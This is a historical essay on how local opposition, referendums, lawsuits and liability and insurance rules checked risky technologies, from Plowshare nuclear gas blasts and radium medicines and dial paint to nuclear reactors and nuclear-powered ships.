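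The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 gave opponents of federal projects information. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a statement of the likely effects and invite comments. The law does not forbid the agency to go ahead. At Rio Blanco, the Atomic Energy Commission published its statement, received many objections and still fired the explosives. *Project Rio Blanco Goes Ahead Despite Environmental Challenges* (1973) records that a Senate hearing and a lawsuit over a state permit for radioactive waste had not stopped the project either.

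In January 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission sent its draft statement on the Wagon Wheel project in Wyoming to the public libraries in Pinedale and Big Piney, where residents quickly borrowed it. They also learned that the gas company, El Paso, could store the radioactive gas from the test but preferred to burn it, because storage would double its costs. Ranchers, teachers, shopkeepers and students formed a committee to study the plan, and more than 500 people came to its meeting in March.

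Local knowledge helped expose gaps in the technical studies, which had left out the irrigation systems the ranchers depended on. The draft statement valued a local dam at $150,000, though it had cost more than $280,000 to build seven years earlier. Wyoming's fish and game commission called the sections on wildlife "wholly inadequate". El Paso sent its engineers back to do a more detailed study, and the critics took this as confirmation that nobody had done the work properly before. Lederer thinks that perhaps nothing damaged public confidence more than the draft statement.

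El Paso had repeatedly promised to drop the project if local people did not want it, and the Denver Public Library's newspaper index records that promise in April 1972. In response, the committee held an unofficial poll on presidential election day that November. Lederer reports 873 votes against Wagon Wheel and 262 for it. *The Wagon Wheel Project*, a history published by WyoHistory, gives 970 and 279. By either count, more than three-quarters of those who took a side were opposed. A company official replied that the vote was "premature" because El Paso had only been considering the project. By then, the company and the AEC had spent $8 million on it.

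The residents next turned to Congress. Lederer credits Teno Roncalio, Wyoming's only member of the House of Representatives, with stopping the project by cutting off its money. Roncalio did try, but the dates make it hard to give him full credit. In January 1973 he joined the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, and less than a week later he announced that the president's budget contained no money for Plowshare tests in the coming year. The administration must have settled that budget before he joined. James Schlesinger, then chairman of the AEC, had also predicted in July 1972 that the test was at least five years away. Public anger was widespread by then and may have influenced the delay, but the government had other reasons to doubt the method, including its cost. Nobody ever cancelled Wagon Wheel, and the residents' committee did not disband until 2006.

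### Colorado takes the decision for itself

After two blasts they could not prevent, Coloradans who opposed the tests sought to amend the state constitution. They needed 50,000 signatures to put an amendment on the ballot and collected nearly 70,000. In November 1974 voters approved it by 399,818 to 291,284, or 57.85 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Amendment 10, Prohibit Nuclear Device Detonation Initiative (1974)*. It took effect on 20 December.

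The amendment, which LegiSource's *Article XXVI Nuclear Detonations* (2023) prints in full, bans detonating a nuclear explosive in Colorado, or putting one in the ground for that purpose, unless two conditions are met. The state's voters must first approve that particular detonation in a referendum. A state official or agency chosen by the governor must also certify that enough money is securely available to fully compensate everyone who might foreseeably suffer harm to their person or property.

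The second condition covers damage from shaking, radiation, other pollution and any other hazard of the explosion. The money for compensation may come from insurance, the company's own reserves, bonds or another party's promise to pay, but not from the state. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. The company would be liable even if something else had contributed to the damage. The amendment took effect without further legislation, and it lets the legislature add restrictions.

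Before the amendment, a company with a lease and the AEC's support could go ahead unless opponents persuaded a judge to intervene. Now it would need the approval of a majority of voters for each new blast. People in Denver, too far away to feel the blasts, would have as much say as those living nearby. Denver voters supplied much of the majority for the amendment, but Garfield and Rio Blanco counties, where the two Colorado tests had taken place, also voted for it.

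The amendment probably did less to slow the scientists down than Colorado Public Radio says. The last Plowshare blast, Rio Blanco, had taken place eighteen months earlier, and the AEC had no plans to fund another like it. The amendment made a revival less attractive, but it did not stop an imminent blast. It is also uncertain whether a state could have enforced such a rule against a federal agency.

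### A ship that could not go home

Japan's nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* had its home port at Ohminato, in the north of the country. Local fishermen opposed its reactor trials, so the crew took the ship out into the Pacific to start the reactor for the first time. On 1 September 1974, with the reactor at 1.4 per cent of full power, neutrons and gamma rays began to escape through the shielding. The leak was small and exposed nobody to a significant dose, but the fishermen blocked the ship's return and kept it at sea until the middle of October. The government got it back into Ohminato only by agreeing to find it another home port.

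Repairs and the search for a port took years. The *Mutsu* completed its trials only in the early 1990s, after the government had built it a new harbour, and it went out of service soon afterwards.

The fishermen succeeded where the protesters at Rulison had failed, though both groups put themselves in the way. One reason is that the AEC was willing to set off the blast with people in the zone, while the Japanese government chose to negotiate. Another is that a blast needs its site only for a moment, but a ship has to keep returning to port, so anyone who can close the port to it keeps that power for as long as it sails.

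### Why more sites bring more opponents

A single gas well could not justify nuclear blasting, because the gas needed a pipeline, and a pipeline pays only if enough wells feed it. According to the 1973 report on Rio Blanco, the AEC planned to follow that test with 12 to 30 more explosions. It would then use 60 to 300 explosions to create 20 to 60 producing wells, which the planners thought would justify a major pipeline. Full development of the Rocky Mountain gas would take 400 to 1,400 explosions over about 35 years. That was far fewer explosions than the 1973 task force envisaged.

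Each of those explosions would have made people living nearby think about their own wells, cattle and chimneys, even if they had ignored a distant test. Lederer reports that full production in the Pinedale field could have meant 40 to 50 explosions a year, some within a mile of the town. The expansion needed to make the method profitable would therefore also have created new opponents. Nordyke writes that the need for hundreds of wells over several decades daunted the companies that might have paid for them, at a time when the public was increasingly worried about the environment.

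A project that needs many sites can be unlikely to get them all, even if each community is very likely to agree. Suppose a project needs 100 sites, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them accept is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

The example assumes that every site is essential. This is roughly true of a canal, where one missing section makes the rest useless, but a gas field can do without some of its wells. If any 90 of the 100 sites were enough, the chance of success would rise from 0.6 per cent to about 99 per cent. A real gas company would have been between these cases, because it could move a well, but only within the gas-bearing rock and away from towns. Speakers at the March 1972 meeting in Pinedale said that the AEC had admitted the method would not pay there if more people lived nearby.

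The arithmetic also assumes that refusals are independent, but people copy their neighbours and read the same newspapers. If all 100 sites always decided alike, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none refused and a 5 per cent chance that all did. Colorado's amendment made decisions within the state more alike because the same electorate would vote on every blast, so a company that lost one referendum could expect to lose the next.

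The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and probably a low one. Plowshare exploded nuclear devices at four places outside the government's Nevada test site. Local opposition helped end plans for at least three more, at Cape Thompson, in Sproul State Forest and near Pinedale. But New Mexico's politicians and newspapers largely welcomed Gasbuggy, and some of the state's congressmen complained that the AEC was taking too long.

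### How well the opponents judged the radiation

The people of Point Hope had good reason to be afraid. An explosion that digs a harbour breaks through the surface, so some of its radioactivity escapes with the dirt. The AEC expected the Sedan crater test to trap most of the radioactivity underground, but the wind carried measurable fallout as far as Illinois, and radioactive iodine turned up in milk in Utah. Sedan yielded 104 kilotons, little more than a third of the yield planned in Chariot's reduced design. The AEC's laboratories later developed much cleaner explosives for digging, but Chariot would have used the earlier kind.

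The opponents' worst fears about the gas wells were mostly wrong. Before Rulison, people worried about broken dams and an immediate release of radiation, but neither happened. Burning the gas later did release tritium, but the AEC estimated the highest likely dose to people near Rio Blanco at less than one per cent of what they received each year from natural sources. Government sampling since the 1970s has found no contamination from either Colorado test in nearby gas wells, streams or shallow groundwater.

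Some residents still suspect that burning the Rulison gas caused cancers. Hayward died of cancer a few years later, and his granddaughter remembers an unusual number of brain cancers in the area. The regional cancer records begin only in 1988, so nobody can easily check. If the doses were anywhere near the official estimates, they are very unlikely to have caused enough cancers for neighbours to notice. But the main instrument for monitoring the gas was poor at detecting tritium, and because of an error in the valve settings it was not working during the first two releases.

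Opponents also had to decide how much to trust the people who gave them the estimates. The AEC promoted the explosions and vouched for their safety, and it had made some public mistakes. At Gnome, the first Plowshare test, radioactive steam burst out of the tunnel in front of invited guests and reporters. A rancher who could not check the dose calculations for the next test might reasonably have assumed the true dose could be much higher.

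A neighbour could accept that the AEC's risk estimate was correct and still see no reason to agree to the project, because most of the gas would have gone to customers elsewhere and most of the profit to the companies. Protesters at Rulison carried a poster by the Aspen artist Tom Benton that read "No contamination without representation". They objected partly to having no say in the decision, which a lower radiation dose would not have changed.

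## How radium medicines and radium paint left the market

Opponents of Plowshare mostly argued about radiation doses that nobody had yet received, but thousands of people had swallowed radium before anyone recognised the danger, and the evidence was in their bones. The two best-known radium products were a tonic called Radithor and luminous paint for watches and instruments. Radithor disappeared within about two years of the first official charge against its seller, while manufacturers kept using the paint for some forty years after it killed its first known victim.

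### What radium does in the body

Radium belongs to the same chemical family as calcium. Most of a swallowed dose leaves the body, but some enters the blood and, like calcium, settles in the bones and teeth. The main form, radium-226, takes 1,600 years to lose half its radioactivity, so whatever stays in the skeleton irradiates it for life. Much of that radiation consists of alpha particles, which cannot get through skin but, inside a bone, strike living cells at close range, including the marrow cells that make blood.

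Radium's damage builds up slowly, and victims developed anaemia, decay of the jaw and bone cancers, often years after they last touched it. In October 1927 pathologists exhumed Amelia Maggia, a dial painter who had died in 1922. They estimated that her body held about 48 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of radium, 99 per cent of it in the skeleton (Coursey, 2022, *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*).

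Experts in 1920 had plausible reasons not to worry. The paint contained radium sulphate, which is a hundred times less soluble than barium sulphate, a compound that doctors give patients before X-rays and that passes straight through the gut. Many doctors also believed small doses of radium were good for people, and the American Medical Association had approved radium solutions for drinking and injection in 1914. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the main dial-painting company in New Jersey, swallowed radium himself to see how quickly it would leave his body.

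### Radithor and Eben Byers

William J. A. Bailey sold Radithor from East Orange, New Jersey. Each half-ounce bottle held distilled water with traces of radium and mesothorium, a form of radium that decays much faster. He sold more than 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930 for a dollar each, at a profit margin of about 400 per cent, according to ORAU's museum page *Radithor (ca. 1928)*. A bottle contained over two microcuries of radioactivity, about twenty times the amount a later American standard allowed a worker to carry permanently in the body, though a drinker would have excreted most of it.

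Bailey's booklet listed some 150 conditions that Radithor was supposed to relieve, from heart disease to wrinkles. It argued that only radium's penetrating gamma rays were destructive, so the alpha rays, which hardly penetrate anything, must be safe, but alpha rays are dangerous when radium is inside the body.

Eben Byers, a Pittsburgh industrialist and former national amateur golf champion, hurt his arm in 1927 when he fell out of an upper berth on the way home from a football game. His physiotherapist prescribed Radithor. Time's *Radium Drinks* reported in 1932 that Byers felt so much better that he sent cases of it to friends and gave some to one of his horses. According to HistoryNet, he drank three bottles a day for two years, which would be about 2,200 bottles. Daugherty's History.com article cites a lower estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 bottles by Roger Macklis, who studied the case.

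In 1930 Byers's teeth began to fall out. By 1931 surgeons had removed most of his jaw, and holes were forming in his skull. He died in March 1932, aged 51. A friend, Mary Hill, had died of radium poisoning the previous autumn.

### Why regulators attacked the advertising

The Food and Drug Administration had no power to ban Radithor. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited manufacturers from adulterating drugs or labelling them falsely, but it did not require drugs to be safe. Bailey accurately described Radithor as radioactive water. A 1912 amendment covered false promises of a cure on the package, but the government had to prove intent to defraud. *Substance of the sun*, a history of radium medicines in America, finds that loopholes in the 1906 system let many of the companies that sold them operate freely.

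The Federal Trade Commission, which policed unfair competition, could at least act against false advertising. It had already pursued two men for selling fake radium, and the case reached an appeals court as *Federal Trade Commission v. Kay* (1929). Their customers may have been better off than Bailey's, whose product contained real radium.

On 5 February 1930 the Commission charged Bailey with making false claims that harmed the public and his competitors. According to the complaint, published with the Commission's order (Federal Trade Commission, 1933), Bailey's so-called laboratory only diluted a concentrate with distilled water. He bought the concentrate from the U.S. Radium Corporation, which ran the dial-painting factory in neighbouring Orange.

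Bailey contested the charges for a year and a half. He gave up in September 1931, after Byers had testified, and the Commission issued its order on 19 December. The order barred him from claiming that Radithor relieved any of the listed conditions, that its alpha rays did no damage, or that it was harmless. It also barred him from using the word "Laboratories" in the company's name. But all eleven clauses dealt with promotion, and none forbade him to sell the water. The lack of a sales ban probably mattered less than it seems, because hardly anyone had a reason to buy Radithor without the claims.

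Bailey later said that the Depression, not the Commission, had driven him out of the business. He had an obvious motive to say so, but the dates give him some support, because the usual sales figures stop in 1930, a year before the order. Falling incomes must have hurt the trade, since a customer who drank three bottles a day was spending more than $1,000 a year. But Bailey had also been fighting the Commission since early 1930, and newspapers had been reporting on radium poisoning among dial painters since 1925, so the sales figures cannot show how much each cause contributed.

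The Depression also does not explain why radium water did not return once people had money again. By then Byers's death had made the product notorious, and in 1932 the American Medical Association had withdrawn its approval of radium taken internally.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and it let the government act against drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed. Congress passed it after a liquid medicine unrelated to radium killed about a hundred people in 1937. Radithor was already gone by then, but *Substance of the sun* credits the stronger laws of the late 1930s with helping to push other radioactive products off the market.

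### The women who painted the dials

Radium paint, unlike the tonic, worked. Radium emits alpha particles, which make zinc sulphide glow, so mixing a little radium into zinc sulphide gives a steady light that needs no battery. Sabin von Sochocky, a doctor in New York, developed a commercial version in 1913, and the First World War brought large orders for instruments that soldiers and sailors could read in the dark. He co-founded the company that later became the U.S. Radium Corporation.

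More than 800 women worked at a radium dial factory in Orange, New Jersey, between 1917 and 1923, according to *The New Jersey Radium Dial Workers and the Dynamics of Occupational Disease* (DeVille and Steiner, 1997). Each painted about 200 watch faces a day. To get a fine enough line, a painter pointed the tip of her brush between her lips, dipped it in the paint, painted a few numerals and pointed it again, swallowing a little radium each time. *Radium girls* (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996) recounts that Grace Fryer noticed her handkerchief glowed in the dark after she blew her nose, but everyone at the factory believed the paint was harmless.

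In the early 1920s former painters began to lose teeth and develop decaying jaws, anaemia and tumours. Doctors first suspected syphilis or phosphorus poisoning. Symptoms differed from woman to woman, and many of the women had left the factory years before. In 1924 a dentist named Theodor Blum examined Fryer's jaw and suspected the paint. The following year Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, established that radium was the cause.

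### What the company did with the evidence

In March 1924 the company hired Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate. He and his colleague Katherine Drinker concluded that conditions in the factory had almost certainly caused the illness. The company held back their report for about a year, and meanwhile told workers, campaigners and government investigators that the report cleared the factory. In June 1925 the company's president, Arthur Roeder, publicly denied any connection between the work and the women's illness. He argued that fifty other factories did similar work and had reported no trouble.

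Roeder's comparison was misleading because the Orange paint contained more mesothorium than radium, and mesothorium gives off much more of its radiation in the first few years, so the women at Orange fell ill sooner. Few people understood this at the time. Workers at a factory in Ottawa, Illinois, began to show symptoms in the late 1920s and early 1930s.

The company also relied on Frederick Flinn, who taught industrial hygiene at Columbia University and had no medical degree. He examined former painters and told them the work had not harmed them. In 1926 he published an article that found no industrial hazard in dial painting, although earlier that year he had admitted to the Drinkers that radioactive material was involved. When he tested the women for radiation, he reportedly held the instrument two or three feet away or let a table block the rays. Flinn later diagnosed Byers.

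It is less clear what the company knew before 1924. Raymond Berry, the women's lawyer, wrote in a letter that von Sochocky had admitted knowing, while the painters still worked there, that they were being harmed, and that others in the company had blocked his attempts to protect them. The letter is only a second-hand account, and von Sochocky died of radium poisoning in 1928. A federal judge later found that the company had been "utterly ignorant" of the danger until 1924.

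### The suit of 1927 and its settlement

Berry sued in May 1927 on behalf of Fryer, Katherine Schaub, Edna Hussman and two of Amelia Maggia's sisters, Quinta McDonald and Albina Larice. Each woman asked for $250,000 (Carter, 2018). New Jersey gave people two years to sue over an injury, and the women had stopped painting dials more than five years earlier. Berry therefore asked a separate court, the Court of Chancery, to stop the company from relying on the time limit.

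He had unusually direct evidence. Radium decays into radon, a radioactive gas, so a person with radium in her bones breathes some of it out. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had once worked for the company, had the five women breathe into an instrument containing an electrically charged strip of gold leaf. Radiation makes the charge leak away, which moves the leaf, and the women's breath made it move at least twice as fast as normal. Hughes also had each woman blow across a zinc sulphide screen under a microscope in a dark room, and the screen flashed every time.

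The company's lawyer attacked Hughes's credentials and got her to concede that she had found only a tiny amount. The company's own experts tested the women that April and reported no radioactivity. They tested again in November 1928, with help from a physicist from New York's Memorial Hospital, and found radioactivity in all five.

By then the case was over. In April 1928 the court had adjourned it until September because some of the company's witnesses would be abroad. The women were dying, and newspapers were outraged. In June the company settled. It paid each woman $10,000, or 4 per cent of what she had asked for, plus $600 a year for life. It also paid up to $7,500 towards the five women's past medical bills and covered their legal costs, but admitted no liability. Time reported two years later that four of the five were still alive. Quinta McDonald had died at 34.

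Berry told a colleague that he expected to win eventually, but that appeals would take at least two more years, and his clients might not live that long. The company also had reason to settle, because it could face many more suits and did not want a sympathetic case to set a precedent. When Berry settled a case for another painter, Mae Canfield, in 1930, the company made him promise never to help anyone else sue it. He kept the promise, and later lawyers had to start without his files or experience.

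### A right to sue that expired before the disease had a name

The company eventually litigated the time limit in a case that suited it better. Irene La Porte painted dials in 1917 and 1918, and for a few weeks in 1920. She was well until the autumn of 1927. Martland diagnosed radium poisoning in October 1930, and she died in June 1931. Her husband sued in 1932.

In *La Porte v. United States Radium Corporation* (1935), the federal district court in New Jersey ruled against La Porte, who had sued over his wife's illness. Any right to sue had arisen by 1920 and would have expired by 1922, at least two years before anyone identified the disease. La Porte could escape the time limit only by showing that the company had deceived his wife or concealed the danger, and the judge found that the company had not known of the danger before 1924. The judge wrote that using the factory's old methods in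 1935 would be "not merely negligent but criminal", but that only new legislation could help people in La Porte's position.

DeVille and Steiner found no later suits or settlements over work at the Orange factory. Fewer than a dozen of its 800 or more painters received compensation.

Workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without requiring them to prove fault, did little better. New Jersey's scheme covered only listed diseases. In 1926, after publicity about the dial painters, the state added "mesothorium or radium necrosis", the decay of bone. This did not help women who were already ill, and Martland noted that it excluded those who would die of radium poisoning without any decay of the jaw. Workers also had to claim within a year of their last exposure, but the disease often took five or ten years to appear, so the new coverage was nearly useless. In 1964 *Radiation Injuries*,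 an article in the Michigan Law Review, still called for new laws because existing time limits were unfair to people whose injuries appeared late.

Nobody had required the company to prove in advance that it could pay for such injuries. Colorado's voters later required that kind of proof from anyone who wanted to set off a nuclear blast.

### Safer work, and another forty years of radium

The lawsuits failed most of the victims, but they helped change how painters worked. According to Coursey, painters had effectively stopped pointing brushes with their lips after 1926. By then Martland had published his findings and the company had settled three early suits, for $9,000, $3,000 and $1,000. Berry's more famous case came too late to have caused that change, but it kept the subject in the newspapers, which helped push a reluctant US Public Health Service to hold a conference on radium in December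 1928 and then survey the industry.

The survey showed that ending lip-pointing was not enough to protect workers. The practice had mostly stopped by the beginning of 1927, but people who started work after that had up to 3.5 micrograms of radium in their bodies, presumably from dust and from their hands. Earlier workers had up to 11.3 micrograms. In 1933 the Public Health Service published 28 recommendations for making the work safer, and the trade continued.

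In May 1941, the National Bureau of Standards set a firm limit on exposure, advising that no worker should carry more than 0.1 micrograms of radium in the body. The nine men who wrote the advice had agreed on an amount they would accept for their own wives and daughters, but they left that reasoning out of the published version. The most contaminated of the newer workers in the survey had carried 35 times the limit.

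The US Navy had pressed for the guidance, presumably because it needed a safe way to get luminous instruments. The limit therefore helped the industry continue. Manufacturers kept using radium until they had other radioactive materials that could make paint glow, mainly tritium and promethium-147, which replaced it mostly during the 1960s. Tritium's radiation is too weak to pass through a watch case, and the body gets rid of most of it within weeks. People accepted tritium behind the glass of a watch, but a few years later it helped keep Plowshare's natural gas, which would have carried it into kitchen stoves, off the market.

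### Why radium was easier to stop than most poisons

Investigators can seldom prove that a particular product made a particular person ill. Radium was an exception because it stayed in the body, where instruments could detect it in the breath of living victims and in the bones of those who had died. Even the company's experts eventually had to accept the result. Someone who sues over a chatbot may have a complete record of the conversation, but no comparable physical evidence of its effect on the user.

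The painters were also easy to find. They had all worked for the company in the same building, often at the same tables. Radithor's customers were scattered across the country and had little reason to connect their symptoms with a tonic, and some may have died misdiagnosed. When the Commission accused Bailey in 1930 of selling something that could cause serious disease, Byers was only beginning to fall ill, so the medical evidence must have come largely from the factory owned by Bailey's supplier. The women's illness therefore did more to end sales of the tonic than to end use of the paint that had caused it.

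People lost little by giving up Radithor or the practice of pointing paintbrushes with the lips. Radithor cured nothing, so nobody needed a substitute. Doctors quoted in the La Porte judgment had written in 1927 that they now rarely used radium in their wards, although they could get it on request, because the results were mostly poor or short-lived. Painters could also easily stop using their lips to point brushes. European workshops already had less dangerous methods in 1917, and American painters used pens and metal pins on some kinds of dial. The practice ended within about two years of the danger becoming public.

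Radium paint would have been harder to give up. Pilots needed to read their instruments at night, and for decades nothing else worked as well, though civilians could manage without glowing watches. Regulators therefore limited how much radium a worker could absorb, and manufacturers stopped using radium only when they had a replacement.

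## Insurance and guarantees against nuclear accidents

The New Jersey dial painters could sue only after radium had made them ill, and most of them got nothing. Liability can stop an activity before it harms anyone if the possible damage is so large that nobody will take part without knowing who would pay. When no insurer will cover the risk, a manufacturer may refuse to handle the fuel, a bank to lend, or a port to let a ship in.

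### What a firm stands to lose

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is $10 billion divided by 10,000, or $1 million a year. But a firm with only $100 million to lose would go bankrupt after paying that much, so its expected cost is only $10,000 a year. If the reactor earns $300,000 a year and benefits nobody else, the firm gains by running it, while society as a whole loses an average of $700,000 a year.

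A law can close this gap by making the firm insure the full $10 billion. The premium would be at least $1 million, so the firm would run the reactor only if the reactor earned more than that, or if the firm could make it safe enough to lower the premium. A government can instead reduce the damages the firm has to pay. It can cap the firm's liability, which leaves the victims with the rest of the damage, or offer an indemnity, a promise to pay damages that the firm would otherwise owe.

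| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost to the firm | Expected yearly cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance rule | $10,000 | $990,000, to victims |
| Compulsory cover for all the damage | $1 million or more | none |
| Liability capped at $500 million, with compulsory cover up to the cap | $50,000 or more | $950,000, to victims |
| Firm pays the first $100 million and the government pays the rest | $10,000 | $990,000, to taxpayers |

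The indemnity compensates victims, but the firm has no more financial reason to be careful than it would with no rule.

The figures in the table apply only if somebody will sell the insurance. An insurer that covered 1,000 such reactors at $1 million each would collect $1 billion a year and expect one accident every ten years, so the premiums would roughly match the claims. An insurer that covered a single reactor would need 10,000 years of premiums to pay for one accident. Insurers may therefore turn away the first few reactors even if they agree the risk is small. If they do, a rule requiring full cover works as a ban, even on a reactor that would earn $50 million a year.

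### General Electric and the aircraft reactor

A large company has more to lose than a small one, so it has more reason to worry about a rare disaster. In June 1951 General Electric began work for the AEC on a reactor for the nuclear-powered bomber, under a preliminary contract that left several points open, including who would pay for an accident. General Electric wanted an unlimited indemnity because a reactor might crash in an inhabited area. According to GAO, the AEC's negotiators replied that General Electric would not be flying the plane, that its ground tests were no more dangerous than the AEC's other development work, and that an accident in an inhabited area was extremely unlikely.

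By December 1952 General Electric had trained its staff for critical experiments, in which engineers assemble enough nuclear fuel to sustain a chain reaction, but it would not accept the fissionable material. In September 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission added an indemnity that would pay out only if funds were available. The company then started some fuel tests in an existing government reactor, but still refused to take enough material for the critical experiments.

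Only the President could approve an unlimited guarantee. The AEC asked for one in February 1954, and the Attorney General recommended an exception for bad faith or wilful misconduct. The President approved the revised version that July, and the experiments went ahead about 18 months late. The AEC said the delay was unavoidable because General Electric had at first also demanded cover for non-nuclear risks. GAO thought three years was too long to spend settling the matter.

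The government kept funding the aircraft until 1961, and the dispute did not decide its fate. General Electric may have agreed that an accident was very unlikely and still have been unwilling to risk all its other businesses for one government contract, so the dispute does not show that the company thought the reactor was especially dangerous.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which let the AEC make such promises routinely, without the President's approval for each one. The government still indemnifies its nuclear contractors under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

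The Act also covered privately owned power reactors. The owner had to show that it could pay a certain amount, usually through insurance, and the government would pay up to $500 million more for each accident. The Act capped total liability at the sum of the two, so the victims of a worse accident could not count on full payment. In the $10 billion example, the government's share would have covered 5 per cent of the damage. The cap helped the companies more than the public money did, because it relieved them of liability for all the damage above it.

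A White House file in the Ford Library (1974) records that Congress had considered liability provisions necessary for the nation to accept power reactors. This government account, written 17 years after the Act, cannot prove that companies would have built nothing without it. But it is consistent with what General Electric had done without such protection.

The current US statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, requires a reactor's owner to buy as much basic insurance as private insurers offer, but no more. Colorado's rule for nuclear blasts requires proof of enough money to compensate everyone, whether or not insurers offer that much cover.

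### One ship, one port at a time

In 1958 Congress extended the scheme to the *Savannah*, with up to $500 million of cover for an accident in the United States or abroad, more than ten times the cost of building the ship. According to the White House file, this protection was "instrumental" in getting the ship into foreign ports.

The *Savannah* still needed permission from each country it visited. The United States made the first agreement for such visits with Greece in June 1962, according to *The Rijeka Draft of a Convention on the Liability of Operators* (Handrlica, 2019). Britain's agreement admitted the ship only to ports that the British government named and required advance notice of its arrival and route (FCDO treaty archive, 1964). The American operating criteria in *Port Operation of the N.S. Savannah* also restricted where the ship could moor and called for emergency plans in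 port.

One purpose of the ship was to develop liability and insurance arrangements for later nuclear ships, and the Maritime Administration's *Nuclear Ship Savannah* says it did so "very satisfactorily". This seems generous, because the arrangements rested on a US government guarantee for a ship the government owned, and a private shipowner could not have copied them.

West Germany did the same for its nuclear cargo ship, the *Otto Hahn*. Its 1968 agreement with the Netherlands capped liability at 400 million Deutschmarks. But Handrlica notes that the ship visited Morocco, Iran, Mauritania, Senegal and Togo without any such agreement, so not every port insisted on a guarantee.

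### The treaty that never took effect

A single treaty would have been simpler, and it seemed worthwhile in 1959, when nuclear shipping was expected to grow. A working group of the US Academy of Sciences predicted about 300 nuclear-powered ships by 1970. In September 1959, maritime lawyers drafted liability rules at a conference in Rijeka, Yugoslavia, and diplomats adopted a convention based on them in Brussels in May 1962.

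The full text is in Tractatenblad's *Convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships and Additional Protocol* (1968), from the Dutch official treaty series. Its main terms were:

- The ship's operator was liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault, except in war. With few exceptions, victims could not sue anyone else, including the reactor's manufacturer.
- Liability stopped at 1,500 million gold francs per accident. That was the value of about 88 tonnes of gold, or roughly $100 million at the official price in 1962.
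- The operator had to carry insurance. The country that licensed the ship decided how much, and had to make up any shortfall below the limit.
- Victims generally had ten years from the accident to sue, which is short for cancers that may take longer to appear. They could sue in the licensing country or in the member country where they suffered the damage.
- A country could still keep nuclear ships out of its ports, even if they complied with everything else.

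Only 28 of the 50 delegations voted for the convention. Ten voted against, including the United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries that then operated nuclear ships. The Scandinavian countries abstained, mainly because they thought the liability limit was too high. They wanted a limit that private insurers could cover without government help. The agreed figure was more than the whole insurance market could then provide, so any country that licensed a ship would have been committing public money. Handrlica writes that this made some signatories reluctant to ratify.

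The dispute over warships was more damaging. Most nuclear ships belonged to navies, and a group of countries led by Britain argued that these ships were a real hazard to the public and to other shipping. The American and Soviet governments strongly opposed including them in the convention. Opponents argued that a warship accident was a matter between governments and did not want foreign courts judging a navy. The convention did include warships, but it protected them from seizure and gave foreign courts no jurisdiction over them, which still satisfied neither government. According to the Ford Library file, a congressional committee wrote as late as 1974 that the United States had a standard practice on reactor liability "in every area except nuclear-powered warships".

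To take effect, the convention needed ratification by at least one country that licensed a nuclear ship and one other country. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 17 signatures in its entry for the *Convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships*. Portugal, the Netherlands and Lebanon signed and ratified, and Madagascar, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria joined without signing, but none of the six had a nuclear ship. West Germany had one and had signed, so from 1968 its ratification would have brought the convention into force. It presumably saw little need to ratify, because it could make its own agreements with the ports it wanted to use.

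The convention's failure cannot have ended nuclear shipping by itself, since the *Savannah* and the *Otto Hahn* both traded without the convention. The ships were also too expensive to run, so hardly anyone needed the rules. A second generation of owners would have had more reason to press for them.

### Why insurers still exclude reactors

Such owners may now be appearing, because a reactor would let a large ship run without burning oil. Three nuclear-ship projects have won approval in principle since June 2026, meaning a technical body considers the early design feasible. *Nuclear Ships Just Cleared Three Design Reviews* (Morgan, 2026) reports that none of them has a construction contract or a country ready to license the ship.

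Their owners could not buy ordinary insurance either. Almost all marine policies contain an exclusion clause that removes radioactive contamination from cover. The two main versions are CL370 and RACE II. *Nuclear Propulsion* (2026), a statement from IUMI, the international association of marine insurers, attributes these clauses to a lack of interest among reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers against very large losses. An insurer willing to cover a particular reactor would therefore have to keep the whole risk itself.

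Mikal Bøe, who runs the nuclear-shipping company Core Power, sums up the consequence in *Modernising the regulatory ecosystem for nuclear-powered ships*: "Without port calls, ships are redundant." Bøe, who has a commercial interest in the forecast, expects insurers to change their minds about new reactors that would need no emergency zone beyond the hull. But safer reactors may not be enough. The law firm Reed Smith warns that without a cap on liability, any insurer willing to take the risk would charge a prohibitive price. Insurers also have no fleet over which to spread the risk, and owners will not build one without insurance, which Bush (2026) calls a chicken-and-egg problem in *Governments would have to foot the bill for nuclear shipping*.

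Work on new liability rules has only just begun. In March 2025 the legal committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, agreed to study liability for alternative fuels (Kühl, 2025, *Report from IMO's Legal Committee (LEG 112)*). In January 2026 a working group recommended that the committee consider a separate regime for nuclear fuel. That April the committee widened the study so that it could include nuclear propulsion, but a summary by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, records no substantive discussion of nuclear propulsion (LISCR, 2026, *LEG 113 meeting summary*). In September, after the launch of an international programme on nuclear power at sea, the head of an industry body said that the technology existed but the legal and insurance frameworks did not (Strong, 2026, *Nuclear shipping a step closer*). The IMO is also revising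 its safety code for nuclear ships.

The new rules will have to join two systems that assign liability differently. Shipping law usually holds the shipowner liable and relies on mutual insurance, while nuclear law holds the reactor's operator liable and relies on money from governments. *Nuclear Propulsion*, a position paper from IACS, the association of bodies that inspect and certify ships, points out that most accidents would involve both systems. A collision or a fire could force the crew to shut down the reactor and the authorities to close the port, even if no radiation escaped. The owner, the reactor operator and their insurers could then argue over who should pay for the closure.

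None of this stopped navies from using reactors, or the Soviet Union from running nuclear icebreakers in the Arctic, because a government can carry its own risk. Even the 1962 convention did not require governments to insure the ships they operated. A private owner has to wait until a government agrees to cover the risk, and Bush reports doubts that governments want to. But once a government agrees, the obstacle can disappear quickly, as it did for American power reactors in 1957, even if the reactor is no safer than before.

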